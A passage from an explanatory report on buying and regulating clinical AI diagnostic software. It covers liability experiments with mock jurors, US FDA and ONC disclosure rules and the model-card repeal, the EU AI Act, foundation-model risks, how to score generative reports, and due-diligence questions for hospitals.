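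Courts have given little guidance so far. According to the website AI Standard of Care, few malpractice cases specifically name AI software, and rulings on ordinary missed diagnoses will probably guide how courts decide AI cases. One of its examples is a $120 million verdict in New York in 2023, after a radiology resident misread a CT scan that showed a blocked artery at the base of the brain.

Most of the evidence on how juries might treat AI comes from experiments with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the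 AI had found it.

These results give radiologists a legal reason to go along with a flag they believe is false. That could lead to unnecessary tests, because many products produce more false flags than true ones.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by the same team. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice and made the same mistake. However, a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy these products to save time.

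Error rates can help in court as well as at the bedside. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. For a radiologist who overruled a correct flag, the equivalent figure is the share of flags that are false, or 1 − PPV. A hospital that has tested the product on its own patients could supply that figure.

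## What must makers disclose by law?

Makers in the United States have had to follow two sets of disclosure rules. One covers medical devices, such as software that reads scans. The other has covered predictive tools supplied with certified health record software since January 2025, but the government has repealed it, effective 28 December 2026. The European Union also regulates devices and is phasing in a second law on AI. In both places, regulators receive far more information about a device than the hospitals that buy it do.

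### Labelling and public summaries of US devices

Every medical device comes with labelling, which in US law includes the instructions for use. For devices that only professionals may use, the FDA's general regulations require makers to state what the device is for, how to use it, and its hazards and precautions. The FDA wrote these rules long before today's AI products, and they don't mention training data.

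Some types of software must meet stricter rules. When the FDA grants a De Novo for the first product of a kind, it can set requirements that later products of that kind must also meet. The rule from the OsteoDetect decision now applies to breast products such as MammoScreen. It requires the labelling to describe the intended patients and users, the compatible imaging equipment, and situations where the software may fail. The labelling must also summarize the performance tests in detail, including the characteristics of the test data and analyses by factors such as patient demographics and imaging equipment.

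A hospital can therefore learn more from the labelling than from the public summary. Therapixel's summary of MammoScreen 4 gives no results for the nine ways the company divided the test data, but the labelling should contain at least a summary of such analyses. The rule doesn't define how much detail is enough. Makers also don't have to post the labelling online, so a hospital may have to ask for it before buying.

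A maker seeking 510(k) clearance must provide either a summary or a statement for the public record. A summary describes the device, its intended use, its predicate and how its technology differs from the predicate's, and briefly discusses the tests that the maker relied on. This loose requirement helps explain why Therapixel could publish results for each center for version 3 but omit them for version 4. In a statement, the maker instead promises to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing, within 30 days of the request. It may withhold trade secrets and details that identify patients.

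The FDA publishes its own summaries for De Novo and premarket approval decisions. But only 61 of the 1,614 entries on its AI list went through those routes, so for nearly all products, buyers depend on the maker's document.

### What the FDA has recommended since January 2025

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) comes much closer to what a hospital needs. It applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions, and includes recommendations for the labelling and the public summary. The table lists the main items on data and performance.

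| Item | What the maker should describe |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Where the training and test data came from |
| Sites | The clinical sites that supplied the data |
| Sample size | The amount of data used for training and for testing |
| Demographics | The make-up of the patient groups in the data |
| Reference standard | How, and with what expertise, the maker settled the correct answers |
| Results | Performance with its statistical uncertainty, overall and by subgroup |
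| Limitations | Known weaknesses, including patients with too little data |
| Monitoring and updates | How the maker will track performance and maintain the model |

These items would provide most of the information missing from Therapixel's summary, such as which hospitals supplied the training data. They would also expose some weak evidence. For example, a buyer who saw that one site had supplied two-thirds of the cancers in a test would know to ask for results from the other sites.

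The FDA also wants makers to explain what the AI contributes to the device, what data it needs and what its output means. It suggests a model card as one way to present this information, and gives an example about three pages long, followed by a sample 510(k) summary that includes a card. If makers included a card in their own 510(k) summaries, which are public, anyone could read it, including hospitals that haven't yet bought the product.

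Even then, the FDA would see much more than the public. In the draft, the FDA asks makers to submit details of how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, how they kept the test data independent, and how they assessed risks and cybersecurity. Much of this would help a hospital judge whether leakage or a shortcut had inflated the results, but the public summary can be far shorter.

The FDA's copy of the guidance is still marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources allow. Final guidance on change control plans for devices in general is on the higher-priority A-list. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026.

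A final version wouldn't be binding either. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that makers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Guidance can still influence makers, because reviewers can ask for missing information before they clear a product. So far the effect on public summaries looks uneven at best. For example, DeepHealth's 2026 summary of Saige-Dx, published after the draft, leaves out the training data.

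### Source attributes for tools inside the health record

Many risk scores inside the health record never go through FDA review, so their makers publish no FDA summary. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, tried to fill this gap. ONC certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, and Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified products support more than 96% of hospitals.

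The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) added requirements for "decision support interventions" to ONC's certification criteria. Makers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. A health-record company had to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool it supplied with its certified software. Most people call this collection a model card.

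| Group | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool and who paid for it |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Known risks and unsuitable settings |
| Development data | 4 | Inclusion criteria, demographics, relevance to the place of use |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps the maker took to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place and who ran it |
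| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on internal and external data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks the tool, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the maker updates the tool and corrects problems |

The makers also had to analyze and reduce the risks of each tool and publish a summary of how they did so. The model card was for users of the software, so hospitals still comparing products and outside researchers had no right to see it.

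A complete card could still omit important information. If no external validation existed, the maker could comply by stating that the information wasn't available. That is useful for a hospital to know, but the rule didn't require anyone to do the missing test. None of the 31 items directly covered how the maker had defined the disease in its training data, and that definition was the main weakness of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. The FDA's draft list does include the reference standard.

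The rule was also limited to algorithms that were part of certified software, according to Health IT Answers. If a hospital bought a risk score from another company and connected it to its record system, that company did not have to provide a card.

### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification program and revising seven, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. One of the revisions was to "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC still repealed the model card requirements, along with the risk management requirement and the duty to keep the information up to date.

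HTI-5 appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). Certified software must provide the cards until 28 December, so a hospital can save copies of them for the tools it already uses.

The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence (SI)", so anyone searching it for "artificial intelligence" should search for that term too. It is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not unusually powerful systems in particular.

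ONC's three main reasons for the repeal were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule (a physician's account in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). At the proposal stage, ONC also cited the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*).

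According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some commenters pointed out that the people who actually read the cards were hospital staff who govern, buy and monitor such tools. The claim that clinicians rarely read them is still plausible, since clinicians have little time for documentation.

The two sides partly judged the cards by different purposes. When the government announced HTI-1 in December 2023, it said the information would help "clinical users" assess the algorithms behind their decisions, as Health IT Answers reported. By that standard, low use at the bedside is a failure, but it is weak evidence of whether hospital committees used the cards. The opponents' case also has a weakness, because comments that committees need the cards don't measure how often committees read them or rejected a tool as a result.

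Several organizations made more specific objections:

- The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other care providers, disagreed with removing the cards, according to TechTarget.
- The American Medical Informatics Association warned of unintended risks from removing criteria on AI transparency, privacy and security (AMIA's *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026)).
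- The medical practice managers' association, MGMA, feared that practices would have to evaluate tools themselves and could face more liability (Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*).
- The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

The hospital association had also opposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria. Pennic reports that the final rule preserves the foundational requirements, so the agency gave way at least in part. The trade body for electronic health record companies, the EHR Association (2026), was happier with the outcome and welcomed several of ONC's changes, though its statement doesn't mention the model cards.

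Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, puts the expected savings at $1.5 billion, and Pennic puts them at $1.55 billion. That total covers the whole rule, so it can't show what the model cards alone cost. It assumes net savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year ($108.1 million / 0.07 = about $1.54 billion).

Some of the work will also move to hospitals. Epic could write one card for its sepsis model and show it to every customer. Without the rule, each of the roughly 200 organizations that use the model may have to ask for the same information, and a small hospital has less power to insist on an answer.

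The argument about overlapping rules is the weakest of the three. It works for tools the FDA has reviewed, but many scores in the health record have never had that review. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports warnings that the repeal would end the only federal transparency mandate for clinical AI inside certified records.

### Tools that neither set of rules covers

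The table shows which federal disclosure rules apply to common kinds of product.

| Product | FDA device rules | Source attributes until 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads scans, slides or heart tracings | Yes | Only if supplied with certified record software |
| Sepsis alert supplied with the record system | Probably, but its maker may never have applied | Yes |
| Longer-term risk score supplied with the record system | No, if it meets the four legal conditions | Yes |
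| Longer-term risk score bought from another company | No, if it meets the four legal conditions | No |

From 28 December, neither regime will cover a longer-term score that meets the four conditions, whoever sells it. A score for readmission within 30 days is a likely example. The FDA's guidance implies that sepsis alerts are probably devices, which would bring them under the labelling rules, but if a maker disagrees and submits nothing, its alert will have no public summary and no card.

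One of the four conditions is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. This partly fills the gap, although the condition doesn't come with a list of 31 items. A hospital can ask a maker that relies on this exemption to show how its product meets the condition. If the maker can't explain what the score is based on, its claim that the product isn't a device looks doubtful.

### The nondiscrimination rule and state laws

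Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 rule extends the ban to decision-support tools. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

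This rule can't replace the source attributes, because it puts the duty on the hospital without giving the hospital any right to information from the maker. It also covers only discrimination, so a score that is equally inaccurate for everyone wouldn't break it.

The focus on inputs can also leave biased tools undetected. The score that predicted medical spending didn't use race, yet it underestimated the needs of Black patients. A search for tools with race as an input wouldn't find such a score, though the general ban on discrimination could still apply to a hospital that used it. To discover the problem, the hospital would have to compare outcomes between groups or know that the maker had trained the model on spending.

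State laws mostly concern what patients should know. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI use in treatment more generally. A California law covers patient communications written by generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a product that marks a scan. None of these laws requires a maker to tell a hospital where its training data came from.

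Colorado went further in a law passed in 2024. It would have required makers of "high-risk" systems to give customers a summary of the training data, the known limitations and how they had evaluated the system. But the law exempted FDA-cleared products and many health care recommendations that a clinician has to act on, so it would have missed much of the diagnostic market. Lawmakers have since postponed it and reconsidered its terms, so a hospital in Colorado should check the current text.

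### What EU device law requires

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker must give hospitals instructions for use that state the device's intended purpose, patients and users, performance, and any remaining risks and contraindications. For software, the instructions must also include the minimum hardware, network and security requirements. The regulation doesn't specifically require the instructions to describe training data or give results by subgroup.

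The fuller evidence is in the technical file and the clinical evaluation, which makers send to the notified body. National authorities can also demand these documents, but a hospital that buys the product can't. Makers have to write a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Most diagnostic software is in one of the two middle classes, which helps explain why public searches for European products find so little.

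### What the EU's AI Act will add

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, treats a medical device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs approval from a notified body, as most diagnostic AI products do. Three of the Act's articles concern data and documents.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires makers to consider where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and which biases and gaps it might contain. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the product's intended purpose, and take account of the place where people will use the product. For example, a maker that trained only on scans from one country would have to consider whether those scans suit hospitals in another. The article doesn't require makers to publish any of this.

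Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, makers must prepare technical documentation before they sell the product. It must describe the origin and main characteristics of the training data, how the maker selected and labelled the data, the tests it ran, and the product's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant to be used on. Makers of medical devices can include this information in the same file as their device documentation.

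Article 13 matters most to buyers because it sets out what the instructions for use must contain. The table compares what the authorities and notified bodies can see with what a hospital must receive.

| Information | Authorities and notified bodies | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Tested level of accuracy, and the measures used | Yes | Yes |
| Known circumstances that can affect accuracy | Yes | Yes |
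| Results for particular groups of patients | Yes | "When appropriate" |
| Information on training and test data | Yes | "When appropriate" |
| Labelling procedures | Yes | Not specifically |
| Test logs and reports | Yes | No |

How much hospitals gain will depend largely on how makers and notified bodies interpret "when appropriate". A maker could argue that a summary of its training data wouldn't help users, or that it had too few patients to report results by ethnicity. A hospital could reply that it can't judge whether a product suits its patients without knowing who was in the data. The maker decides first, although the notified body may disagree when it reviews the instructions.

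Despite this uncertainty, Article 13 is stronger than the FDA's draft guidance because it is binding. A large company that breaks its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until 2 August 2028, and this group includes medical devices and therefore most diagnostic AI products.

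Software that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first may have to comply earlier, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes emergency patient triage. Software that moves a scan up a radiologist's queue does a different job, but if it is made for emergency departments, its maker would be wise to get legal advice on the earlier date.

The high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that deadline. A hospital could therefore use an older product for years without receiving the information Article 13 requires.

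The duties could change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk rules wouldn't apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Supporters see this as a way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but buyers could lose the disclosures required by Article 13 unless device law included something similar. Anyone planning a purchase for 2028 should check the proposal's outcome.

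### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, based on older EU law, require labels and instructions for use but don't specifically mention training data. In 2024 the UK regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing transparency principles for machine learning devices, but makers don't have to follow these principles.

In the English National Health Service, a safety standard called DCB0129 requires the maker of a health IT system to identify how it could harm patients and produce a safety report. The hospital needs this report to meet a companion standard, DCB0160, which requires it to assess the risks of using the system locally. The report should help staff understand what happens if the product misses a case or goes offline, but it doesn't have to include accuracy by subgroup.

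Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark. If makers send the same instructions to British and EU customers, British hospitals may get some of the information that Article 13 requires, even without an equivalent British law.

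## What changes when a product is built on a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. A maker that starts from one may need fewer labelled cases of its own. But if another company owns the foundation model, the maker may be unable to answer some of a hospital's questions.

### How makers build on a foundation model

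The first step, pretraining, takes a huge amount of data, but the data doesn't always have to be labeled with diagnoses. For example, an image model can learn by filling in hidden parts of X-rays, and a text model by predicting the next word of a report.

The maker then adapts the model. One way is to train a small extra part on labelled scans, so that the product scores each finding on a fixed list. Another is to train the model further on pairs of scans and reports, so that it writes text. Or the maker can leave the model unchanged and add written instructions (prompts), a search tool that fetches reference documents, and filters that block unwanted output.

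Sometimes the customer's data shape the product too. Lunit offers a service for building models that reflect an imaging provider's own data, which it says can be done within "a matter of weeks". The service's first model writes chest X-ray reports and came from a collaboration with SimonMed, a large US outpatient imaging company. As with a sepsis model that each hospital retrains, good results at one provider wouldn't show how well another provider's version works.

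### What the maker may not know

| Hospital's question | Maker trained the whole model | Another company owns the foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data did the model learn from? | The maker should know | The maker may know only the data it added |
| Were the test cases kept out of training? | The maker can check | The maker can't rule out pretraining |
| Has the model changed since the test? | The maker decides when it changes | The owner may change it |

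Makers that use another company's model may have little information about its training, limitations or updates, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). For example, a maker could fully describe the 50,000 scans it used to adapt the model but not know whether the pretraining data included any data from children.

Contamination, the second row of the table, is a form of leakage that the maker can't prevent by separating its own patients carefully. If the owner collected pretraining data from the internet, they may include public X-ray collections that makers also use for testing. Contamination probably inflates test results most when the model was trained on a test scan together with its report, because it may then reproduce the answer from the report. Training on the scan alone is less serious, but it can still make that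 scan easier for the model than a new patient's would be.

The safest way to avoid contamination is to test on scans taken after pretraining ended, or on scans that have never left a hospital's archive. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for device makers, gave similar advice in 2024. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA now lists contamination among the problems with public test sets. Another is saturation, when most models score so high that the test no longer separates good ones from bad.

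The third row matters most when the maker reaches the foundation model through the owner's online service. The owner can replace the model without notice, and the product's output may change even though the maker has changed nothing. A maker can reduce this risk by running its own fixed copy or by getting a contract that guarantees a particular version. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. A predetermined change control plan helps less here because the maker may not know what changes the owner is planning.

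Some makers avoid much of this by owning the foundation model. Harrison.ai trains its own radiology models, and DeepHealth describes the model behind its Chest XRay product as proprietary. A hospital can reasonably expect these companies to answer all three questions.

### Fixed findings and free text

*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that DeepHealth's Chest XRay is one of the first cleared products of its kind based on a foundation model. It marks findings such as lung nodules and a collapsed lung, as older detection software does, so a hospital can measure its sensitivity and specificity in the usual way. If the test cases are new to the model, the result is valid even if no one knows what was in the pretraining data.

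A generative product produces new content, such as the text of a report. Aidoc's First Read does this for chest X-rays. The text can differ between two runs on the same image, and it can mention findings that nobody planned to test.

Software that drafts reports may generate the text, or it may insert fixed findings into standard sentences. A hospital considering a tool such as DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software should ask which method the tool uses.

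### Has any regulator authorized a generative product?

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorized any generative diagnostic product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had reached the same conclusion, more cautiously, in June. No later US authorization was known by early December.

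In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that guides people with diabetes through insulin dosing. Its maker bills it as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. The FDA's public summary describes voice and chat mainly as ways to enter data, and the doctor sets the dosing rules. The clearance shows that a language model can be part of a cleared product, but not that the FDA has accepted one for diagnosis.

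Several report-drafting products have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives the maker closer contact with the FDA and priority in review. First Read received it in June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced one for its drafting software in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology*, 2026). The designation doesn't permit sales. Harrison.ai notes in its announcement that its software is still investigational and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

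Other regulators have gone further. In June 2026, South Korea approved M4CXR, a generative diagnostic product that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 device (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug*).

The European examples have different uses. Prof. Valmed uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from validated medical sources, and is approved in a medium-to-high risk class (heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*). Tandem Health has a certificate for a tool that writes consultation notes.

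### How to measure free text

Suppose an X-ray shows a nodule in the right lung, fluid around the left lung and a broken rib. A draft report mentions the fluid but puts the nodule in the left lung, leaves out the broken rib and wrongly reports an enlarged heart. The draft would pass a test that checked only whether it mentioned a nodule, but a surgeon who relied on it could examine the wrong lung.

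Specificity has a further problem, because there is no limit to the number of things a report could have invented but didn't. Evaluators can instead count errors among the findings that are present or stated:

omission rate = findings left out / findings present

invention rate = findings invented / findings stated

In the example, the draft omits one of three findings and invents one of the three it states, so both rates are 33%. If the evaluator counts a nodule reported on the wrong side as both missing and invented, both rates become 67%, even though the text hasn't changed. A hospital therefore needs to know the scoring rule before it compares two products. It also needs a separate count of serious errors, because a missed rib fracture and a missed collapsed lung count equally in these rates.

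There is no agreed rule for what makes an AI-generated radiology report accurate. In *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, the Korean blogger jryoungw asks whether a report has to match a radiologist's wording or only contain every clinically important finding, and whether it has to describe harmless variations.

Evaluators need to test consistency separately, by running the same case several times. If a product mentions a broken rib in 80% of runs, the chance that it mentions the rib in all of five runs is 33% (0.8⁵). A test with one run per scan would not reveal this variation. A maker can often reduce the variation through the model's settings, but consistent output can still be wrong, for example if the product omits the rib every time.

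Another approach is to ask radiologists whether they would accept the draft. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a test of KARA-CXR, a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports from 42 institutions in South Korea and the United States. Seven thoracic radiologists judged its reports by a standard criterion, which allowed minor revision, and a stringent one, which allowed none. The difference between the two pass rates is the share of drafts that needed only minor revision, but the rates don't show what kinds of errors the drafts contained.

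Harrison.ai reported more recent figures in November. In a pilot reader study, radiologists finished their reports in 49% less time with the draft than without it (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test covering 14 important types of finding, the draft contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second figure is promising but covers only the radiologist's errors. Suppose radiologists working alone find 900 of 1,000 abnormalities. If the draft includes 63 of the 100 they miss and they accept them all, they gain 63. But if the draft also leaves out 7% of the other 900 and they follow it each time, they lose 63 and the benefit disappears. Radiologists would probably catch many of these omissions, but the experiments on wrong advice described earlier suggest that they wouldn't catch all of them. A draft could also score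 well on this measure by listing every possible abnormality, so the 63% means little without the rate of invented findings. The time saved is also hard to interpret, because radiologists may be typing less or looking less carefully.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. It is neither guidance nor policy. On its web page for the paper, the agency adds that the paper doesn't set out what evidence it will expect from makers, or settle whether the ideas fit its existing legal powers. Even so, a trade publication called it draft guidance the day it came out, according to Innolitics. A salesperson who claims that a product "meets the FDA's generative AI framework" is wrong, because no such framework exists.

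Formal policy could take years, and in the meantime individual clearances set precedents. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance until years later.

The FDA is considering two scales for judging a product's risk. The first measures how much the software does, from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting on its own. The second measures the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. Advice on treating poison ivy ranks low on the second scale and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the output doesn't lower the risk.

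Software that drafts radiology reports can be hard to place on the FDA's two scales. A radiologist reviews the draft, which limits the software's independence, but a patient could die if the draft omits a collapsed lung. The FDA also asks whether risk is higher when the user is a generalist, such as an emergency doctor who reads the draft at night. Covington notes that the agency doesn't explain how positions on the scales relate to the existing device classes, or how much evidence each position would require.

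**Competency.** The approach to testing before sale borrows from how doctors qualify. It starts with benchmarking, which means running the finished product, not just the foundation model, through a large set of prepared tests. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups. The last column applies each group to a product that drafts X-ray reports.

| Group | What the tests cover | Possible question |
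|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies, limits of the product's purpose, uncertainty | Does the draft express doubt about an unclear shadow? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, analysis, measurement, communication | Is the nodule's size correct? |
| Generalizability | Repeated runs, reworded inputs, subgroups | Does a second run give the same findings? |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, use of other software, human checkpoints | Does it wait for approval before ordering a follow-up scan? |

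The maker would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. It could use past patients' data, run the product silently, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study. The agency would allow a language model to grade the results if that model is independent of the maker and of the foundation model's owner. Using a model would make large tests cheaper, but someone would still have to check its grades against those of human experts.

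*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that most of this is ordinary device testing under new names. Its more serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should determine the performance a product with varying output must reach. For example, a maker can measure an invention rate of 2% precisely and still not know whether that rate is acceptable.

**Monitoring.** The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for falling performance. Innolitics supports this approach because a study before sale covers one version at one time, while monitoring can catch later failures. That argument is strong for a model whose owner can change it. But Innolitics' customers would also save money,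 and some failures would affect patients before anyone detected them.

Reviewers also need large samples to catch rare errors reliably. If 1% of drafts contain a serious invented finding, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none (0.99¹⁰⁰), and it takes about 300 drafts to lower that chance to 5%. Who would do this reviewing isn't settled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how to divide monitoring between makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Lenz adds that the agency has previously said data collected after sale could fill gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such data.

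### What a master file would reveal, and to whom

A master file is a confidential file that one company gives the FDA for reviewers to use when they assess another company's product. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared it to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company. The FDA suggests that owners of foundation models could voluntarily file the same kind of information. The entries below follow Hall Render's description.

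| Information | FDA reviewers | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the pretraining data | If the owner files it | Only if the owner shares it | No right to see it |
| Known failures and results by subgroup | If the owner files them | Only if the owner shares them | No right to see them |
| Promises to announce updates | If the owner files them | Through its contract | Only if the maker passes them on |
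| Tests of the finished product | Yes | Yes | Public summary and labelling |

A file would help hospitals indirectly, because a reviewer who saw that the pretraining data included a public X-ray collection could question a test that used the same collection. But a general description of the data may not show whether it included a particular scan. The file wouldn't authorize the foundation model for any medical use, and the product's maker would still have to show that the product is safe and effective.

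Foundation model owners may not bother to file. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Owners could have more incentive if product makers began to favor foundation models whose owners had filed, since a file could make the review of the makers' own products easier.

### The competing comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers are campaigning to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, on the grounds that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that also supports responsible innovation.

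The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, accepts the two risk scales in principle. But it doesn't want them to become new device classes, and warns that makers would design products to fall just inside a lower category. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for standards that the FDA develops with industry. It would also replace tests of general "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a product performs, along with a statement of where the product fails. This last change would help hospitals, since a product could do well on average across many tasks and still fail at the one they bought it for.

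The providers are right that a hospital can't inspect a model when even the product's maker can't. Their argument is weaker for local errors, such as when a hospital gives a draft meant for radiologists to staff who can't check it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, divides responsibility in a similar way. She told MedTech Dive that makers should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

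The two sides' demands conflict most over monitoring. If the FDA lets makers sell generative products with less evidence and without having to monitor them, hospitals will have to find the errors themselves, and small hospitals have the fewest staff to do it.

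## What should a hospital ask for, and how can it check the answers?

A hospital has the most influence over a maker before it signs the contract. It can insist on written answers and make the purchase depend on a test with its own patients.

### Questions for the maker

| Question | What a good answer contains | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Which version are you selling us, and for what use? | The exact intended use, the version number and the authorization that covers it | Which patients and staff may use the product |
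| Whose data did the model learn from? | Hospitals, countries, years, machines and exclusions, plus what the maker doesn't know about any foundation model | Which patients to include in the local test |
| What counted as disease? | The definition, who applied it and how they settled disagreements | Whether the product suits the clinical problem |
| How did you keep test cases out of training? | Separation by patient and by hospital | How far to trust the maker's figures |
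| How accurate was it at hospitals that supplied no training data? | Sensitivity and specificity at each hospital, with the number of ill patients | Whether a local test is worth the effort |
| In which patients does it do worse? | Known failures, and results by age, sex, ethnicity and machine, with the number of ill patients in each group | Where to restrict its use |
| What is the threshold, and can we change it? | The value, how the maker chose it, and results at several others | How many alerts staff will get |
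| What does it need from our systems? | Machine models, image types or record fields, and what happens if one is missing | How to install it |
| How will it change? | A notice period, test results for each update, and a way to wait or go back | Contract terms and monitoring |
| May we test it and publish the results? | Yes, in writing, with access to the scores as well as the flags | Whether to sign |

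"We don't know" can be a useful answer. If a maker doesn't know whether its training data included pregnant women, the hospital can avoid using the product on pregnant patients until it has tested how well the product works for them. An assurance that the data were "diverse" doesn't help the hospital decide which patients to use the product on.

A hospital can check some answers against the regulator's database, the labelling and published studies. If a salesperson quotes a sensitivity of 95% and the labelling gives 88%, the figures may come from different versions of the product or different thresholds. The maker should be able to explain which figure applies to the product on offer.

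Advisory Board (2025) summarizes a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book, in which 80% said it was difficult to verify makers' claims without formal governance. At 70% of their organizations, at least one AI pilot had failed because of weak endpoints, a poor fit with the workflow or gaps in the data. Endpoints are weak if nobody has properly defined success before the pilot starts.

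### How existing checklists compare

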